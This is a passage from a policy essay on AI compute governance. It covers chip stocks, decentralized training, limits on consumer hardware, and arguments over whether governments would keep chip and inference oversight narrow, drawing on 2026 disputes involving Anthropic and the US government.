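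That is a lot of chips for a company to hide, but fewer than Plan A already assumes a government might hide. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 at about 15.7 million H100 equivalents. If the 1.5% of chips that the planners expect to miss is a share of the world's total, it comes to roughly 235,000. A government that gathered them all could train eight such models at once. Plan A allows for a secret project that stays too far behind to matter, but cheaper training makes it harder to guarantee that the project would stay behind.

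### Training without a large data center

The 2023 comment predicted that training would escape oversight by spreading over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes two developments that people often confuse. Large companies already train single models across several of their own data centers, as Google has done with Gemini. Those sites are still huge and easy to find, so this makes little difference to inspectors. Volunteers and small companies are also pooling chips over the internet, with nobody in central control, which could make inspection much harder.

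So far their models are small. Alexander reports that the largest successful run reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and Epoch AI gives the same figure when comparing compute with models such as xAI's Grok 4. But these runs have been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold at the frontier. If both trends continued, they would reach frontier scale in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI doesn't expect that to happen this decade, mainly because it doubts that such projects can gather enough chips. It compares them with two earlier networks. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins for medical research, could perform about 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at its peak. A network with as much money invested in its equipment as Bitcoin's could perform about 3 × 10^27. Decentralized training could therefore reach today's frontier if it drew investment on Bitcoin's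 scale, but not if it only matched Folding@home.

These comparisons reassure anyone worried that amateurs will overtake the leading labs. They are less reassuring if models above a fixed level of capability are dangerous, however far they are behind the frontier. The largest decentralized training runs Epoch AI found used about 6 × 10^23 operations. If that figure kept growing 20-fold a year, it would pass 10^26 in under two years, which is more than most of 2026's Claude models used. Decentralized runs would get somewhat less out of each operation than a data center does, and growth that fast may well stop sooner. Still, Epoch AI concludes that these projects limit which models a government can regulate by watching large data centers.

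But the runs so far have used AI chips, just in different places. A rule that covers only large clusters would miss these runs, while Yudkowsky's rule against keeping AI chips outside registered data centers would still cover them. Monitoring would have to spread to everyone's computers, as the critics predict, only when people can train AI without these chips.

That is a long way off for frontier models. Small chips working together are much less useful than their raw speed suggests. Plan A estimates that training one such model would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and Alexander comments that even the Chinese government couldn't secretly enlist that many. But the share needed for a fixed capability shrinks as training improves. At the table's rate of sixfold a year, it would fall to between 0.1% and 0.3% after two years and to about one device in 100,000 after five. The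 world has several billion phones and computers, so that would be tens of thousands of devices, and criminals have hijacked more than that to send spam. All the doubts about the table apply even more strongly here, because nobody has trained anything close to a frontier model this way.

### Limits on consumer hardware

Plan A has a fallback for consumer devices. If production seemed on course to double, governments would turn to tradable permits or redesigned chips. Alexander expects production to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, or earlier if AI sets off an economic boom. He describes the permits as in effect a temporary tax, which would hold production down until manufacturers could design chips that cannot train AI. The tax and the limit on production would then end. Nobody would need a license for a laptop or have to give up one they already owned, and if the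 boom never came, governments could skip these measures entirely.

Doubling production is an odd trigger, because better algorithms have the same effect as more hardware. At a growth rate of sixfold a year, algorithmic efficiency doubles in less than five months. Plan A would presumably slow that rate, since researchers test new methods on the chips it controls, but a government that watched only factory output could miss the efficiency gains, which are the larger change.

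The obvious objection to the fallback is that it restricts what people may do with computers they own. Alexander is right that this isn't surveillance, because a chip that cannot train AI sends no information to anyone. But it would be a new kind of limit on general-purpose machines, and it would affect students, scientists and hobbyists who have done nothing suspicious. It might also be hard to block AI training without also blocking other work, since training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, and so do many scientific programs. Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when it slowed Ethereum cryptocurrency mining on some of its gaming cards. The company then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit, and within about a year miners had defeated it altogether. Restrictions built into the circuits would be harder to undo than Nvidia's, but also harder to correct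 if they blocked something harmless.

Redesigning new chips would do nothing about the billions of devices people already own, which would keep working for years. If tens of thousands of old laptops could train something catastrophic, a government determined to prevent it would have to find out what people were running on their laptops, and the critics would be right about surveillance. The limits on research that Scher and colleagues prefer would require watching researchers instead of laptops.

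### Buying time

Defenders of compute governance mostly accept that it will become less effective, but argue that gaining time is still worthwhile. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explain the reasoning in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better algorithms let more people reach any given level of capability, but they also help the developers with the most chips go further, so those developers tend to reach a dangerous capability first. If governments watch them, they learn about the danger before it spreads and can use the time to prepare defenses, which the researchers say will be needed.

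By the table's figures, a rule covering only clusters of 1,000 chips or more would give a little under two years between the first such model and the first one trained on a cluster too small for the rule to cover. A rule covering clusters as small as 16 chips would give about four. That is enough time to patch a lot of software, but probably not to rebuild a country's defenses against pandemics. Stricter rules give more time but require watching more people. In this example, the extra two years come from inspecting university departments and small companies.

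Mowshowitz hopes to use the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote in 2023 that he hoped it would be solved well enough before anyone had to decide what to do about ordinary hardware. A solution would help most with accidents, since few people want to train an AI that acts against them. It would help less with people who want to cause harm or don't bother to take precautions. Stopping them would still require defenses, perhaps including well-aligned AI systems much stronger than anything they could train at home.

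If neither alignment nor the defenses are ready in time, compute governance can't help any further, and governments face the choice Mowshowitz described: restrict ordinary hardware and monitor the old machines, suppress the research, or let anyone train a dangerous system and hope. He hasn't said which he would pick. A libertarian can reasonably object that a state with a chip registry and a decade's practice using it would find the first option much easier than a state starting from nothing. But if training is getting cheaper at anything like the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, refusing the registry now won't prevent the choice, and without compute controls there would be less time to prepare for it.

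## Would governments keep the oversight narrow?

Inspecting a few companies may be enough for years, but a government could still decide to watch more than it needs to. The reader who answered Mowshowitz in 2023 doubted that officials would choose the least intrusive design. This reader wanted defenders of compute governance to consider the drawbacks of the system governments would probably build, rather than those of the best system anyone could design.

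The same reader worried that a government with the power to decide which capable AI systems may exist could forbid the ones it dislikes. If AI systems come to do most of the thinking that matters, people will need them to accomplish much of anything. The reader allowed that such a power might still be necessary to prevent some other catastrophe. Mowshowitz's discussion of warrants and chip-counting mostly concerns what inspectors would see, but a government can abuse a licensing power without searching anybody.

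The comparison between AI chips and uranium also gets weaker here. Inspectors can make sure that uranium goes to power stations without knowing what households do with the electricity. AI chips work for their users directly, so an inspector checking whether a chip is doing something forbidden has to learn something about what those users asked for. A specialist who had advised the US government on chip export controls made this argument on LessWrong, after months of looking for a mechanism that would pick out only the dangerous computations and leave the rest private. The specialist concluded that there probably isn't one, though some export controls and customer checks still seemed justified. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, want such mechanisms but agree that current technology doesn't offer any that people could trust. Rules that only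 count chips avoid this problem, because inspectors can enforce them without knowing what the chips are doing.

### Vague laws in the wrong hands

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the political argument at length in March 2026, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He calls the development of superintelligence terrifying and thinks nobody is qualified to manage it. He wrote the piece after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because the company wouldn't let the military use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

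Patel thinks the vocabulary of AI risk is so vague that a law based on it would give a would-be despot "a fully loaded bazooka". An official could call a model manipulative for telling users that the administration's tariffs are misguided, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. Safety researchers use "autonomy risk" for the danger that an AI acts against its operators' wishes, and an official could apply the term to any model trained to refuse illegal orders.

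He has a precedent for this kind of reading. The Patriot Act of 2001 let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. With a secret court's approval, the National Security Agency used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, on the theory that some of them might later prove relevant.

Patel also thinks a shortage of staff has protected people from surveillance more than the law has, and that AI will end the shortage. He estimates that a cheap model could examine one frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million security cameras for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. On this view, a company that can refuse such work is worth protecting.

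His argument is strongest against rules that depend on judgment. A limit of 10^26 operations or a register of chips leaves officials little to interpret. But fixed thresholds go out of date as training gets cheaper, and the obvious replacement, testing what models can do, requires someone to decide which capabilities are too dangerous. Rules that keep up better with the technology therefore tend to give regulators more discretion.

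Patel would instead ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would also be unacceptable if a person carried them out. He would add laws against the government's use of AI for mass surveillance and censorship. He points out that free societies regulated the weapons of the Industrial Revolution without giving the state control of every factory.

*Ninety-five theses on AI* argues that rules based on use or risk often cover far more than rules aimed at a technology, and cites the European Union's AI Act. It calls compute thresholds "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets" when they serve as a temporary way to select labs for testing and disclosure. Banning uses can also mean more monitoring of users, because a company that has to stop people from planning attacks with its model has to examine their requests.

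Something like this already happens without any ban. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander recounts that OpenAI closed a person's ChatGPT account months before that person killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees had debated whether to alert the police, but the company decided against it. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned OpenAI's executives to discuss when they should report users.

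Patel admits that regulation could help companies adopt costly precautions that none would take alone, but he doesn't know how to design a regulator that wouldn't tempt a government to seize control of AI. His position also depends on a forecast that many companies will stay competitive. He agrees that if only one organization could build overwhelming weapons, it shouldn't be a private company.

### Who could read the requests?

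Most of Plan A's chip rules concern businesses, but its verification system would reach much further. The United States and China would each need to confirm that the other's data centers were doing only permitted work, and the plan relies partly on network taps, which copy the data passing between machines. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on LessWrong, objects that governments would then be physically able to read almost everything people ask an AI. Because Plan A forecasts that most of the economy will run on AI, the critique compares the taps to giving the government access to every file on your computer.

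Plan A does include zero data retention, a rule that an AI provider keeps no record of users' requests and the answers. But by the critic's account it limits how much computing power can run under that rule:

| Treatment of users' data | Worldwide cap, in H100 equivalents | Compared with all AI chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention | 100,000 | 0.6% |
| Probabilistic zero data retention | 100 million | 6 times as much |
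| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 6,400 times as much |

"Probabilistic" presumably means providers keep a random sample of the records. If the world ever reached all three caps, the full guarantee would cover about one chip in a million.

A hundred thousand H100s can still handle a lot of conversation. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights for each token (a word or part of a word), at two operations per weight. At the 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second assumed earlier, each chip would produce 2,000 tokens a second, and together the chips could write roughly 1,500 words a day for every person on Earth. Real systems would produce less. The cap might therefore leave enough computing power for private chats, but it would not leave enough for businesses whose AI agents work around the clock, and the critic mainly worries about a society that depends on such agents.

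The *AI 2040 transparency plan* sorts AI uses by risk. Providers would have to log what AIs do when they build robots or chip-making equipment, or do research relevant to engineered pandemics. Chatbots and most corporate work, including medicine and law, could run without records, although automatic filters would still check for misuse. Only models behind the frontier would get the full privacy guarantee. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, told Luisa Rodriguez in a podcast interview that the plan's demand for total transparency applies to AI research, and that people should "obviously" have privacy when they talk to ChatGPT (summarized in Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

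The critic doesn't doubt that the oversight is meant to be narrow, but says nothing in the plan makes governments keep it that way. "They have a hope, which is not a plan," the critic writes of its authors. If China starts a forbidden training run, the United States has good reason to object, and the plan gives it a way to retaliate. But China loses nothing if the US government starts reading Americans' requests. The critic therefore expects governments to drop the privacy rules and keep the rest.

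A Plan A author replied that surveillance would be worse on almost any other path, because fewer companies in fewer countries would have frontier AI and the public would see less of what they did. The author thought only a complete shutdown could plausibly be less frightening, and added that Plan A would still work fairly well with a much larger share of private inference and no ban on new open-weight models. Another commenter warned that dropping the ban would let terrorists engineer pandemics. The reply was that this would probably happen eventually, but that defenses built in the early 2030s might prevent the worst.

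These concessions improve the plan as written, but they don't make its privacy rules any harder to abandon. A commenter argued that every plan to spread power has a near-identical alternative in which the people carrying it out keep the power, and that they would rationally choose the alternative. Alexander, who supports the plan, concedes a version of this. He worries that a less idealistic government could ban open-weight models and skip the rule that makes companies publish their research, which is meant to stop anyone from monopolizing AI. The plan's author answered that power can be more or less concentrated, and that several governments, some of them democracies, are much better than one dictator. That is true, but it doesn't give any of those governments a reason to protect its citizens' requests.

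The arguments over open-weight models are more evenly balanced. A company can run such a model on its own servers, where no AI provider sees its requests. The critic compares this to strong encryption, which enough people use that using it isn't suspicious, and which therefore protects even those who don't use it. But Patel points out that open-weight models also help governments. If every leading company refused to analyze camera footage, officials could wait a year or so and run an open model that was good enough. The critic thinks governments will probably ban these models with or without Plan A, but doesn't see that as a reason to stop fighting the ban.

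Some commenters thought Plan A would change little, because the US government can already access conversations on American companies' servers. Another replied that the government can compel a company to hand over recorded conversations only when it has good reason to suspect wrongdoing, so it would have to lie to the company to abuse this power. Direct access to the hardware would bypass the company. This is the critics' best point about the taps, because a company that receives a demand can refuse it or take the government to court.

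### What governments have already done

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, similarly complained that Plan A's verification system would catch countries that break the deal but wouldn't prevent governments from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already see into data centers, take over a company's work under the Defense Production Act, or block a model with export controls. It says the taps would spread this power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only the US government can see now. A commenter objected that a government uses up political capital when it exercises its existing powers, and that it may lose in court. Three American cases from 2026 bear on this.

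The mildest example is the January policy on selling chips to China. Most of it resembles ordinary trade regulation, but one condition also applied to publishing models. Chipmakers had to certify that their customers had promised not to disclose the weights of any model trained on the chips without informing the US government.

In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The government feared that people would use Claude Fable for hacking and terrorism, according to Alexander, and allowed its return only after Anthropic promised more safeguards. The models were back on July 1, less than three weeks after their withdrawal. Lawfare's October article on the outcome is titled *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. No law had created such a system, and a June executive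 order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic is the most troubling. Patel notes that Congress wrote the supply-chain authority in 2018 to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military hardware. He thinks the Pentagon could reasonably have refused to buy from a supplier that reserved the right to cut it off, but he objects that the Pentagon also tried to damage Anthropic's other business.

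In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

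Patel thinks the Pentagon's conduct shows what officials would do with a law written specifically for AI. One could also conclude that refusing to pass AI-risk laws wouldn't have protected Anthropic, because officials used existing statutes about exports and military suppliers. Both readings fit the facts. A new law would still add to the government's powers unless it also restricted them, and the California ruling suggests that a company sometimes has a chance to win when the government relies on a law that fits the case poorly. A statute that plainly authorized the government to block dangerous models might have taken that chance away. But it could also have required evidence and a hearing, which would have helped in June, when outsiders had no good way to judge whether Fable was more dangerous than its competitors.

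### Choosing between dangers

Mowshowitz, by contrast, argues in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that if people deny governments good tools for fear of abuse, governments will grab bad ones in a crisis, "as we have recently seen". The June order is a plausible example. But Patel could answer that a government with good tools would keep the bad ones too.

Mowshowitz went further in August on The Cognitive Revolution, where he described concentrated power and uncontrolled competition as two terrible options. If one group controls the most powerful AI, it can be careful because it doesn't have to match a more ruthless competitor, and it can keep some decisions for humans. But that group then makes the decisions for everyone. If many groups have such AI, competition keeps them all from holding back, so people hand over more and more decisions to AI until humans can no longer compete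 and nobody is in charge.

Mowshowitz thinks people tend to accept one danger to avoid the other, and that their choice often depends on which one they understand. In his view, those who understand the abuse of power choose whatever avoids it, then hope that superintelligence isn't real or that things somehow work out. This describes some critics better than Patel, who takes superintelligence seriously and acknowledges that he has no solution. Safety advocates can make the same mistake when they understand runaway AI and simply hope that governments won't abuse their power.

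Mowshowitz doesn't claim to have a good answer either, and mainly concludes that the world should slow down while it looks for one. He does favor an antitrust waiver that would reduce the state's power by letting AI companies test each other's models and make safety agreements without fear of prosecution. Kokotajlo adds a reason for people who fear their own government to want a deal. He told Rodriguez that a president could use superintelligence, unlike nuclear weapons, to win a domestic political struggle.

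### Guardrails

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues expected governments to be tempted to overreach and proposed limits on compute governance. They would exempt small-scale computing and chips that aren't used for AI. Governments would develop and adopt methods that protect privacy, and would use compute controls only where acting before any harm occurs is justified. Regulators would regularly reconsider which hardware to control, and every control would have substantive and procedural safeguards.

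The limits on scope would answer much of the 2023 reader's worry about needless monitoring. If compute controls are reserved for harms that can't wait, the rest can be left to laws like the ones Patel prefers. The 2026 cases mostly test the procedural safeguards. For the June order, these might have included published reasons, a deadline and a quick appeal to a judge. For Plan A's taps, officials might need a warrant to read any request, and an outside body might check compliance.

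All of this depends on governments obeying their own rules, and on courts, which have so far split over the Pentagon's rules. An expiry date would depend less on either. If a chip registry or licensing power lapsed every few years unless the legislature renewed it, officials who wanted to keep it would have to publicly defend how they had used it.
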